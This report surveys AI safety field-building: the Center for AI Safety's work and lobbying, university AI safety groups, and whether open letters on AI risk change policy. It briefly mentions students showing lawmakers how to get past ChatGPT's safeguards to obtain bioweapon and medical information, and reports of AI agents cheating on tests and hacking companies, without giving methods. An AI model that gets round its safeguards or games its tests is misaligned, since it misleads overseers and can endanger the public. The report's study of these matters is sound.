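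The center has run workshops and prize competitions for people already in the field. Its SafeBench competition offered $250,000 for new ways of measuring safety, split into five prizes of $20,000 and three of $50,000. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation, provided the money. A December 2024 workshop on AI agents, held at one of the main machine-learning conferences, received 51 papers and accepted 34.

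The center's newsletter reaches the most people. It had more than 24,000 subscribers at the end of 2024, three times as many as a year before. Readers don't need a technical background.

These figures all count people. The argument for field-building is that some of the people who take a course will later run a safety team or draft a law, but the figures don't measure whether that happens, and calling participants "future leaders" assumes it will.

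### The turn to the general public

The Center for AI Safety now puts much more effort into reaching the general public. It calls public awareness "the single biggest bottleneck in AI safety" in another job advertisement, *Chief of Staff / Program Operations (Public Engagement)*. In 2026 it launched three initiatives within about a week to get online creators, the music industry and Hollywood to talk about AI risk. It said openly that the purpose was to increase public pressure for regulation.

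It has also published an online dashboard that estimates lost wages per person in each American state, using the number of job cuts attributed to AI and the average salary of the affected workers. The estimates depend on those attributions, and a company may blame AI for cuts because that looks better than blaming falling sales. Although lost wages are far removed from the risk of extinction, the dashboard makes sense as a bid for the attention of voters who worry more about their jobs than about losing control of AI. As a measurement, it is weaker than the benchmarks.

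### The Action Fund

The centre leaves most of its lobbying to its sister organisation, the Action Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* dates the fund's formation to July 2023. The fund launched publicly in Washington a year later, with speeches by Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, and French Hill, a Republican congressman. According to the CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team*, its executive director, Varun Krovi, was a chief of staff in Congress and helped to shape the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip-making.

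The CAIS Action Fund has four stated priorities: American leadership in making AI chips, the security of computing hardware, the prevention of malicious use, and American leadership of international cooperation on safety. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* argues that the United States depends almost entirely on Taiwanese factories for its AI chips, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would leave American AI far behind.

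It supports the Chip Security Act for related reasons. The bill would require advanced AI chips to include a way to verify their location. According to an estimate in the CAIS Action Fund's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Endorses the Chip Security Act*, smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024.

The center's website promotes a "new proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation", which appears to be *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. Krovi called the paper "a call to action" in the CAIS Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*.

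The paper's central idea resembles nuclear deterrence. If one country came close to building an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would have a strong reason to sabotage the project, first by hacking and in the extreme case by attacking the data centres. If every government knows this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. The paper also recommends keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and building up the American chip industry. Knowing where the chips are helps with all three efforts.

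Deterrence only works if each side can see roughly what the other is doing and both know what would provoke an attack. AI progress is harder to monitor than missile silos. A government might miss a secret project or attack a harmless one, and such an attack could start the escalation the plan is meant to prevent. The plan also leaves open how AI is overseen inside a country, because it restrains governments through their fear of each other and does not by itself let anyone inspect a company such as OpenAI.

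The Action Fund's appeal to national strength probably gets officials who fear losing to China to listen, but it is close to an argument developers use against regulation, that America must not slow down. The CAIS Action Fund's *Joining the ASAP Coalition* announces that the group has joined a coalition, led by two senators, that aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030. In September 2026 the group also signed the letter asking Senate leaders for binding standards. The two positions are compatible if the standards apply only to the most dangerous models, though an official who heard only one of them would get a misleading impression of what the group wants.

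The Action Fund says that in 2024 it secured $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, by organising a bipartisan letter from members of Congress. Congress hears from many people when it sets budgets, so the letter may not have led to the funding.

In June 2026 the centre added another Washington body, the Frontier Security Institute. Its leader, Isaac Harris, served 23 years in the US Navy and later advised the defence secretary on China. Jeremy Pelter, a former acting commerce secretary, is chief operating officer. The institute is meant to help the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress buy, govern and use frontier AI. It will begin with how to secure advanced models and how military users test them. People who object to military AI will not like this work, which is partly a service to the Pentagon as a customer. But the Pentagon is a large customer,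 and it can refuse to buy models that have not been independently tested without needing a new law.

### Research and campaigning under one roof

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, released in November, said that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its own pledges, and concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

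*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety said Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally from its safety policy in February, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. Outsiders can check at least the first two claims against Anthropic's published documents.

The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the mathematician Peter Scholze and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside the founder of PauseAI. A group without standing among scientists would have struggled to assemble this list. The episode also shows some independence, since Anthropic's chief executive had signed the centre's own statement on extinction risk three years earlier.

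Anthropic responded in a comment to Nolan (2026), published in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that it wants to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can also succeed commercially. The comment restates Anthropic's strategy but does not address the charge that it weakened its pledges.

The centre was less straightforward about its own part. In its press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety said it had "joined" the coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks told newsletter readers that the centre had led the statement, and both contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the centre. This is a small matter, but an organisation that asks companies to be candid should say plainly which campaigns it runs.

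The Center for AI Safety's links with Anthropic's competitors are more serious. An undated job advertisement from the centre describes Hendrycks as a safety adviser to xAI, Kim came from xAI, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin signed the statement. These links give Anthropic's defenders an easy reply, though they don't make the charges against Anthropic false. They are also a reason to want the centre to scrutinise xAI just as closely.

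The centre campaigns against one developer while scoring every developer's models, so it has to persuade people that its scores are fair. Peer review provides some assurance, and leading conferences accepted several of the centre's 2024 papers, including the two on HarmBench and the weapons questions. Publishing the tests provides more assurance, because a company that doubts its result can run them itself. The centre can still choose to study whatever will help its campaigns, and it appears to have done so with the wage-loss dashboard, which did not go through a conference.

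Hendrycks is both a campaigner and a researcher. He is an author of the April paper on the wellbeing of AI models, which describes inputs called "euphorics" that make models measurably happier. Five months later, Hendrycks (2026) warned in *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay in the centre's magazine AI Frontiers, that utilitarians at AI companies, people who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. These positions are consistent, since a person can measure the wellbeing of AI models and refuse to let it outweigh human survival, but a reader who comes to the essay first may wonder why his own centre is working out how to make the models happy.

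## What do university AI safety groups do?

University AI safety groups are student clubs that teach members about the risks of advanced AI and help some of them find work on those risks. Like the Center for AI Safety's courses, they bring people into the field, but they meet in person, usually over a free dinner, and most of their members have not yet chosen a career.

### Student clubs, research centres and campus campaigns

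Members of these student clubs are volunteers who fit AI safety work around their degrees, unlike the professional researchers in academic groups, with which the clubs are easily confused. Carnegie Mellon's CoRe Safe AI, for example, is an academic group that publishes papers, holds events and advertises a postdoctoral job on its *Connect* page.

Other students campaign about AI in their own teaching. In autumn 2026, activists at the University of Warwick in England proposed a motion for their students' union to lobby the university about AI. They wanted staff to declare any AI tools they use, students to be able to finish every course without AI, and a guarantee that AI would never grade students' work, according to *Students are lobbying for a university-wide ethical AI stance* (Deakin, 2026). Students voted on the motion from 2 to 6 November. The campaigners also objected to the energy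 that data centres use and to companies training AI on students' essays. But they addressed their demands to the university, and meeting them would not let anyone inspect a developer's models.

### A term at Virginia, MIT and Harvard

The University of Virginia's group, VAISI, began its autumn 2026 programme with an interest meeting and dinner on 26 August. Students then had until 6 September to apply for two introductory "fellowships", which are unpaid reading groups, one on AI safety and one on AI policy. VAISI also offers research opportunities and connects members with mentors and with people who can help them enter technical or policy careers.

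MIT's group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), started its eight-week fellowship about a month later. MAIA's *Get Involved* describes sections of about ten students who meet weekly in the group's office with two facilitators. Students have no homework, and applicants need no background in the subject. At Harvard, the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) runs two fellowships of the same length. AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* expects applicants to know the basics of machine learning, while its policy fellowship also takes lawyers and political scientists. Each Harvard fellowship has drawn more than 100 applicants a term and accepted about half.

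The introductory reading group is similar across campuses, but MIT's group stands out for what it can offer afterwards. Those who finish the fellowship can apply for membership, which includes 24-hour office access, computing power for experiments, weekly research discussions and hired teaching assistants for a course in machine-learning engineering. Members also meet visiting researchers in small groups, with recent guests from organisations as different as OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Every term, the MIT and Harvard groups take students, professors and professionals on a weekend retreat, where students may meet future employers.

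### What a reading fellowship covers

Groups borrow freely from each other's syllabuses. BASIS, the Berkeley group, adapted its policy course from Harvard's, and many technical courses start from one published by BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches AI safety online. The policy programme that Brown University's group, BAIST, ran in autumn 2025 is typical. Students met for two hours a week and spent about half of that time reading in the room and half discussing what they had read. The first six sessions covered:

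- Session 0: foundations
- Session 1: an introduction to machine learning
- Session 2: the risks from advanced AI systems
- Session 3: safety standards and regulations
- Session 4: the tools available to policymakers
- Session 5: compute governance, the use of control over AI chips and data centres to regulate AI

The first week of a draft syllabus from AISST opens with four items that the group estimates take 57 minutes in total: twelve and a half minutes of a popular video on neural networks, a paper on what AI means for national security, and two short articles on the pace of AI progress. AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* lists the questions students go on to discuss, such as whether legal liability could make developers more careful, how well American export controls on chips have worked, and what compulsory disclosure by developers could achieve. Students also compare a pause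 in AI development with American dominance and with international cooperation, so the course covers much of the dispute among the advocacy groups without telling students which side to take.

The technical courses spend more time on how developers train language models, how that training can go wrong, and what researchers can learn by examining a model's inner workings. AI Safety UCI, at the University of California, Irvine, calls its eight-week course a "first step in exploring a career in technical AI safety research".

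Organisers of university AI safety groups have learned not to rely on homework, because many participants skip or skim what they take home. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide from around 2024, pools the experience of organisers from 13 groups. In a poll of about 15 of them at a workshop, reading during the session beat reading at home by nine votes to two. Eight two-hour meetings give participants 16 hours, which is enough to follow an argument about AI policy but far too little to prepare anyone for a research job.

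### Research projects and other next steps

Groups find it harder to give students research experience than to teach them, because few people on a campus are qualified to supervise research. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative reported in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, a review of 2024–25, that no professor had been actively interested in the subject and that outside mentorship programmes filled up quickly. The organisers then tried pairing faculty mentors with experienced students who managed the projects. More than 30 students answered the first call, and six projects ran that summer.

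Georgia Tech reported in April 2026 that members of its AI safety group had published 13 papers at leading conferences in two years. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student who recruits undergraduates there for his projects, said he considers the group "like a third lab". But the university's article also presents as a success a student who used his contacts in the group to start predicting protein structures, which may be good science but isn't AI safety work.

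Organisers elsewhere are less sure that clubs should do research. At the workshop, they voted only seven to five in favour of research projects as a next step, and groups that had tried such projects reported mixed results at best. Many organisers prefer to send members to programmes such as SPAR, which pairs beginners with experienced researchers for part-time projects online. In autumn 2025, SPAR had 309 participants in 55 countries, according to Kairos, the American non-profit that runs it.

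### Kairos, and how many groups there are

Kairos supports most of the organised work to start and improve student groups. In July 2025, it took over funding for AI safety groups from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Kairos's Pathfinder programme gives each organiser an experienced mentor. Each new group first receives $500, then longer-term funding based on a budget that the organiser and mentor draw up together. The money mostly pays for meals, rooms and similar costs. Some graduate students may also receive a stipend for organising.

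Kairos (2026) reported that Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a term to more than 100. In the same announcement, it said Coefficient Giving had granted it $50 million to fund all its programmes for the next two years. For student groups, Kairos plans to hire regional organisers who each look after several campuses, and to let organisers spend time with other groups to learn from them.

Published counts of university AI safety groups tend to cover programmes rather than countries. About 70 groups existed worldwide around 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pathfinder programme supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos, but this excludes groups that did not take part. *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory, lists a "very active" group at Oxford, and students have started one at the University of Buenos Aires. The most precise national figure is for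 the United States, where only 37 of the top 100 universities had a group in July 2026, according to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups*.

Nobody seems to publish a worldwide total of participants. Georgia Tech's fellowship takes more than 70 students a term, and Harvard's two fellowships take about 100 in total, but these groups are among the largest.

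The founders of the Virginia and Santa Barbara groups lead the Seeding Initiative, a Kairos-funded effort to find students who could start groups where none exist. They think these campuses lack founders, because starting a group means leading alone at first, becoming known as "the AI safety person" on campus, and giving up a great deal of time. Groups remain fragile once founded because their organisers graduate. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, warns that groups can "easily fall apart without strong organisers".

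### How much advocacy do they do?

Student groups do little direct advocacy, though Georgia Tech's has done more than most. In February 2025 its members showed lawmakers in Congress how to get past ChatGPT's safeguards and make it produce information on biological weapons and reveal sensitive medical data. About a dozen members also spent three weeks writing responses to two federal consultations on AI strategy. The organisers were pleased with the effect on their reputation at Georgia Tech, but did not claim to have changed any lawmaker's mind.

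Elsewhere, advocacy mostly reaches students through guest speakers. Harvard's group and a law school society invited Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, to talk about California's and New York's AI laws and the fight against federal pre-emption. Only people with a Harvard ID could attend. Max Mendoza, the president of Bruin AI Safety at the University of California, Los Angeles, told a Daily Bruin columnist that the main obstacle is "shaping the incentives of various actors" (*UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that*, 2026). The argument for oversight also starts from incentives, though Mendoza did not call for a law in that remark.

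In Georgia Tech's article, Yixiong Hao, a co-director of the university's group, explained the preference for recruiting. He thinks he can do little about AI directly in the next three to five years, and that he has "higher leverage in convincing smart people to work on neglected problems". If he is right, the groups' contribution to oversight will come later and through other organisations. MIT's group already has alumni on the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models.

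It is not clear that fear of losing funding explains the caution. Eli Rose, who led the Open Philanthropy team that funded such work, wrote that a leader's involvement in protests would probably not, on its own, matter much to the team's decision on whether to fund a training programme. The caution may also be fading. Kairos has noticed people in its programmes becoming more involved in politics, for instance by canvassing for candidates who care about AI safety, but it does not say how many.

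### Do the groups change careers?

The figure that supporters quote most comes from a 2023 survey by the Coefficient Giving team that funds this kind of field-building. The team asked 329 people who worked on preventing global catastrophes, or seemed likely to, to name the four most important influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by team member Asya Bergal, reports that 82 of them (25%) named a university group, more than named anything else. 80,000 Hours came second with 66. Respondents wrote in their own answers rather than choosing from a list, which makes the result more convincing.

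But the team surveyed only people who had entered the field or looked likely to. Someone who attended a reading group for a term and then became a dentist would not have been surveyed, so the results can't show what share of members the groups influence. The team also ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants.

The result is also harder to apply to AI safety groups in particular, because few of them existed in 2023. Harvard's group ran its first introductory fellowship in autumn 2022. Many respondents were probably thinking of effective altruism clubs, which belong to a movement that tries to find how people can do the most good with their money and careers. The Seeding Initiative nonetheless cites the survey as a reason to start AI safety groups.

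Individual histories show more clearly how a group can influence someone's career. Adam Kaufman already thought superintelligence would be frightening, but did not expect it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined the group's reading programme, made most of his close friends there, and met the head of Redwood Research at a retreat. He then trained with MATS, a selective research programme, and now works at Redwood. Bergal chose him and the others she quotes because she thinks their work is important, so their stories can't show how often groups have this effect.

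Kairos has tried to count the former participants who now work full-time on AI safety, using an AI agent to search for them and staff to check each case by hand. It found about 80 at organisations it considers committed to AI safety. Kairos calls the estimate conservative and believes it deserves much of the credit, partly because many of the 80 hadn't been involved with any other AI safety programme. But the total covers all of Kairos's programmes, including SPAR, and Kairos acknowledges it can't be sure how many would have found such jobs anyway.

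Georgia Tech's AI safety organisers ran a fellowship for 16 groups of six to eight students in 2024–25. They estimated that fewer than a fifth of fellows become engaged members, or at most about 25 people in a year. But more than 90% of the organisers and engaged members had come through the fellowship, which explains why they keep running it.

Estimates of how soon people start doing useful work also depend on who is counted. Kairos estimates that its most promising people take five to nine months, but for Pathfinder this means roughly the top 30%. An organiser at the University of Chicago, replying to the Georgia Tech review, thought a beginner would probably need at least three years to reach an organisation that does good research. Both estimates could be right, but three years may be too long if AI keeps improving at its present speed. Georgia Tech's organisers had already decided to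 spend less time training new undergraduates.

Harvard's group turns away about half its applicants, so it could better test its effect on careers by comparing people it narrowly accepted with people it narrowly rejected. No group appears to have published such a comparison.

### Criticisms of the groups

One complaint is that the groups recruit from a narrow set of people. At the organisers' workshop, participants voted nine to two for accepting fewer than half of applicants to introductory courses. Everyone agreed that groups should hold members-only events and remove inactive members. The Seeding Initiative's 36 priority institutions are mostly selective or well known, though they include large state universities and two historically Black institutions, Howard and Spelman. Organisers reply that they have little time and few mentors, and that a committed group keeps its members longer.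 At least one group is less strict. On its *Get Involved* page for autumn 2025, it told students not to worry if they were not "the 'typical' AI safety person". Selection makes sense for a club that prepares people for research, but it is a handicap for a movement that also needs voters and wants to be taken seriously outside elite universities.

Ties to effective altruism also cause trouble. Many AI safety groups grew out of effective altruism clubs, and the two have shared funders. Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact — University Group Support* (2023) records a grant of $405,254 for both kinds of group in London. The movement's reputation suffered after the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and one of its main donors. Some organisers fear that the connection puts off students who care about AI but dislike effective altruism. Others value the shared friendships and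 motivation. The workshop voted 9 to 3.5 (the tally includes half-votes) against the view that joint social events were fine. Kairos has since separated the funding too, and sends effective altruism groups to other funders. The ideas are harder to separate, because Coefficient Giving has roots in the movement.

Organisers are also divided about how frankly to talk to recruits. Nearly all thought advertising should mention catastrophic risk, but they voted 8 to 3.5 against being "as truthful as possible" in outreach if that meant sounding as gloomy as some of them feel. They may have objected more to the tone than to the honesty. Still, a student deciding whether to change careers has a right to know what their recruiters believe.

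Those decisions can involve serious sacrifices. Kairos reports that more people are dropping out of university to work on AI safety, and the Chicago organiser knew of three. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI whatever their skills and experience. Another replied that the field also needs managers, recruiters and communicators, and that in some of its decision letters Kairos encourages people who might do more good elsewhere to consider doing that instead.

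The most serious criticism of the groups is that they supply staff to the companies they worry about. Gabriel Wu, a former director of Harvard's group, works on alignment at OpenAI, and MIT's group lists OpenAI and Anthropic first among its alumni's employers. Whether these jobs count as successes depends on whether one wants the most careful developers to stay ahead or all developers to stop.

Defenders argue that a programme can help safety even if half its recruits go on to make AI more capable. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, adding 500 to each side lowers the ratio from ten to one to seven to one. The actual split seems to be much more favourable to safety than half and half. In the same discussion, someone from MATS said that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every job in capabilities. But MATS trains researchers, most of whom are further along than members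 of a student club, and the clubs have not published comparable numbers. The calculation also depends on the two kinds of work being separate. One critic pointed out that research which makes today's models more reliable can help a company build stronger ones without solving the problem of controlling them.

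## Do open letters and public statements change anything?

Open letters and public statements about AI have given politicians words to quote and made fear of catastrophe more respectable, but they have rarely changed what developers do. The most famous demand, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause, did not lead to one.

### How a statement works

A researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone may keep quiet if she assumes her colleagues would think she is a crank. If hundreds of them sign the same sentence, she learns that they share her worry, and all of them know that the others know. Game theorists call this common knowledge. The introduction to the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* describes creating it as the purpose of the text. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the same reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a July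 2026 petition by employees of AI companies.

A list of signatories also saves other people work. A journalist can report that hundreds of experts are worried without judging the technical argument, and an official can quote a Nobel laureate rather than defend an alarming opinion alone.

But the number of signatures doesn't show what share of the field agrees. On the evening the employees' petition came out, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The rest may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen the petition. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the same day, has 267 anonymous signatures out of 1,134, so some employees probably did fear the consequences.

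Surveys are better evidence of expert opinion than open letters. Scher and colleagues cite one from 2023 in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Surveys are less useful to newspapers, though, because they have no famous names attached.

### Four statements compared

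| Date | Organiser | What the signatories wanted | Signatures | Heads of leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 | None from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction, with no specific policy | Hundreds | All three signed |
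| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A prohibition on superintelligence until two conditions are met | More than 50,000 | None of the three |
| July 2026 | AI company employees, with help from non-profits | American support for an international effort to make a slowdown possible | 1,134 at launch | Anthropic's signed; OpenAI endorsed it as a company |

The March 2023 letter appeared about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop on their own.

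Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It named no law, deadline or company.

The 2025 statement was nearly as short but demanded much more. It called for a ban on superintelligence until the technology had strong public support and there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition on superintelligence*. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 prominent signatories on the first day, including Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's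 national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety.

The signatories interpreted the statement differently. One called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" in Asia Times. Russell, who also signed, thought it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*. The wording allows both readings because it doesn't specify who decides when scientists have reached a consensus.

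### Why company leaders signed some and not others

Signing the 22-word statement made the head of an AI company look responsible without committing the company to any change. "A global priority" might mean more research, stricter laws, or making sure that a careful company develops advanced AI first.

A chief executive who signed a demand for a pause would have had to stop training and lose ground to rivals, or keep training and look like a hypocrite within weeks. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the March 2023 letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". The letter did not bind its signatories, and Elon Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year he signed it.

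The employees' petition of July 2026 calls on the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development once AI does much of the work itself. The signatories want these tools in place before anyone decides whether to use them. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz credits the petition's success to this distinction between having the tools and using them, to the choice of "pacing" over "pause", and to its vagueness about how bad the danger is. People could sign without sharing a view of the risk or believing it was already time to slow down.

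Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This helps explain why the company endorsed the petition. It also means that one of the companies a slowdown would restrain helped word the request for it.

Soft wording attracts more signatures but makes them harder to interpret, because people can sign the same text for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed a petition for international coordination to pace automated research because "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely hard and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panic. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several such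 disagreements and names two non-profits that helped organise the petition, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the text "softpedaling", since it opens with AI's promise and never mentions that the technology might kill everyone.

Some press coverage missed the distinction the signatures depended on, between asking for a way to pace AI and asking for a slowdown. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7 New York, 2026) carried a CNN report that presented the petition as a request to slow down. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) stated that it was not a call to stop. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they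 don't want a pause".

Companies can also support several letters at once. Four days before the petition, Microsoft led a public letter in defence of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon, and that OpenAI joined later. OpenAI's support for this letter is hard to reconcile with its support for pacing, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The letter also shows that opponents of restrictions can supply officials with impressive lists of signatories.

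### What happened after the 2023 statements

The clearest evidence that a statement had an effect is a politician quoting it or giving it as a reason for a decision. Much of what followed these four statements would probably have happened without them.

A year after the March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that companies had since made "vast investments" in infrastructure for training larger models. OpenAI was not training GPT-5 in the spring of 2023, but Altman said that had been the company's plan regardless of the letter, and he rejected the letter's approach. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

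The letter reached Congress. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, senators asked Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed it, about a pause. Another signatory, the investor Ian Hogarth, became head of the British government's AI taskforce that June. Signing evidently had not disqualified him, though he had also written a widely read essay on the subject. Some commentators credited the letter with giving governments a new sense of urgency, but its effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which ministers could try for themselves.

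The extinction statement has the best-documented record of use. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in September 2023, in a speech that proposed an international panel of experts on AI. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it the next month in a speech announcing an AI safety institute. Both were raising an idea that many listeners would find far-fetched, and the statement gave them a respectable source short enough to read aloud.

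Still, Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement appeared, and discussed "existential threats" with them. The statement gave him something to quote in support of a policy he was already moving towards. In the joint declaration from his summit at Bletchley Park in November, governments warned of "catastrophic" harm but did not mention extinction. The statement contributed even less to the EU's AI Act, because the Commission had proposed it in 2021.

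### What happened after the 2025 and 2026 statements

The 2025 statement received wide coverage, from the Associated Press to Fox News, but no major government has adopted the ban it calls for. Its most detailed use so far is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which describes what the prohibition might look like in practice. They already wanted a halt, and they admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

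The aftermath of the employees' petition is harder to untangle because so much else happened that summer. Several events that seem to follow from it have other explanations:

- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require audits and transparency reports, came too early to be a result. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, five days before the petition, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.
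- In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI models to that bill. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, links his proposal to the Hugging Face breach.
- House members who wrote to their leaders in September urged Congress to respond to "warning shots before true catastrophes occur", as FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reported. That phrase suits the summer's hacking incidents better than a petition.

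The petition's language did spread. On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on developers to agree on a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. Their appeal, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), refers to initiatives to "pace the frontier of AI development". The legislators did not mention the petition, and gave reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies as their reason. But the phrase had been the petition's title five weeks earlier, so they probably borrowed it, directly or through the press.

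Dario Amodei, who signed the petition, used the same phrase in the title of his September essay. But White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* gives his reasons as the breach and self-improving AI, not the petition. In early June, almost two months before the petition, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. So in Anthropic's case, the petition mostly recorded a position the company already held.

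The petition may have done more for people outside the companies. In mid-September, Brad Carson, the former congressman behind the Public First election network, published an appeal to Congress titled *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down* (Carson, 2026). The title relies on the authority of insiders. By then he had more recent examples than the petition, including Amodei's essay and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

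Coxon also signed the July petition, along with more than a thousand others, but he became widely known only when he resigned six weeks later. He gave up his job and unvested shares, which is stronger evidence of sincerity than a signature.

The petition's main request also depends on governments that its signatories cannot easily influence. When Amodei proposed international limits in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused American companies of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down.

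### What polls show

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, and did before the events of 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. In the spring of 2025, Gallup found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Gallup's result is more persuasive because respondents had to choose between keeping the rules and developing AI faster.

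Results for stronger measures depend more on the wording. In April 2023 YouGov told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the pause letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. About 69% did. The same month, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults a different question about a pause and estimated support at 51%, with 25% opposed. YouGov's introduction gave respondents a reason to support a pause and told them that prominent people already did, which may account for some of the gap.

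The Future of Life Institute published its own survey of 2,000 American adults with the 2025 statement. According to a comment under *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), only 5% supported "fast, unregulated development", and 64% thought that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe, or should never be built. The 64% includes both people who would accept superintelligence on certain conditions and people who would never accept it. The institute was also campaigning for a ban, and defenders of the present policy would not choose the word "unregulated".

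### Do expert warnings change minds?

The most thorough psychological tests of whether public statements change beliefs are on subjects other than AI. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. In each, some participants read that scientists overwhelmingly agree. The message raised their estimate of how far scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but moved their own beliefs by only 0.12. This means that a person who had read the message would give a higher estimate of scientific agreement than a person who had not about 65% of the time, but would hold the stronger belief only about 53% of the time. If the message had no effect, both figures would be 50%.

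Support for policy seems to change even less. Večkalov and colleagues (2024) tested messages about the scientific consensus on climate change on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The standard message corrected many participants' misconceptions about what scientists think and slightly strengthened belief in climate change, but it did not directly increase support for public action.

These results probably set an upper limit on what one reading of an AI statement can do. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree about the cause of global warming, while AI researchers are divided about the risk of extinction, so an honest message about AI would have to be weaker. But the experiments tested single messages, and a successful statement can reach people repeatedly through politicians and newspapers they already trust.

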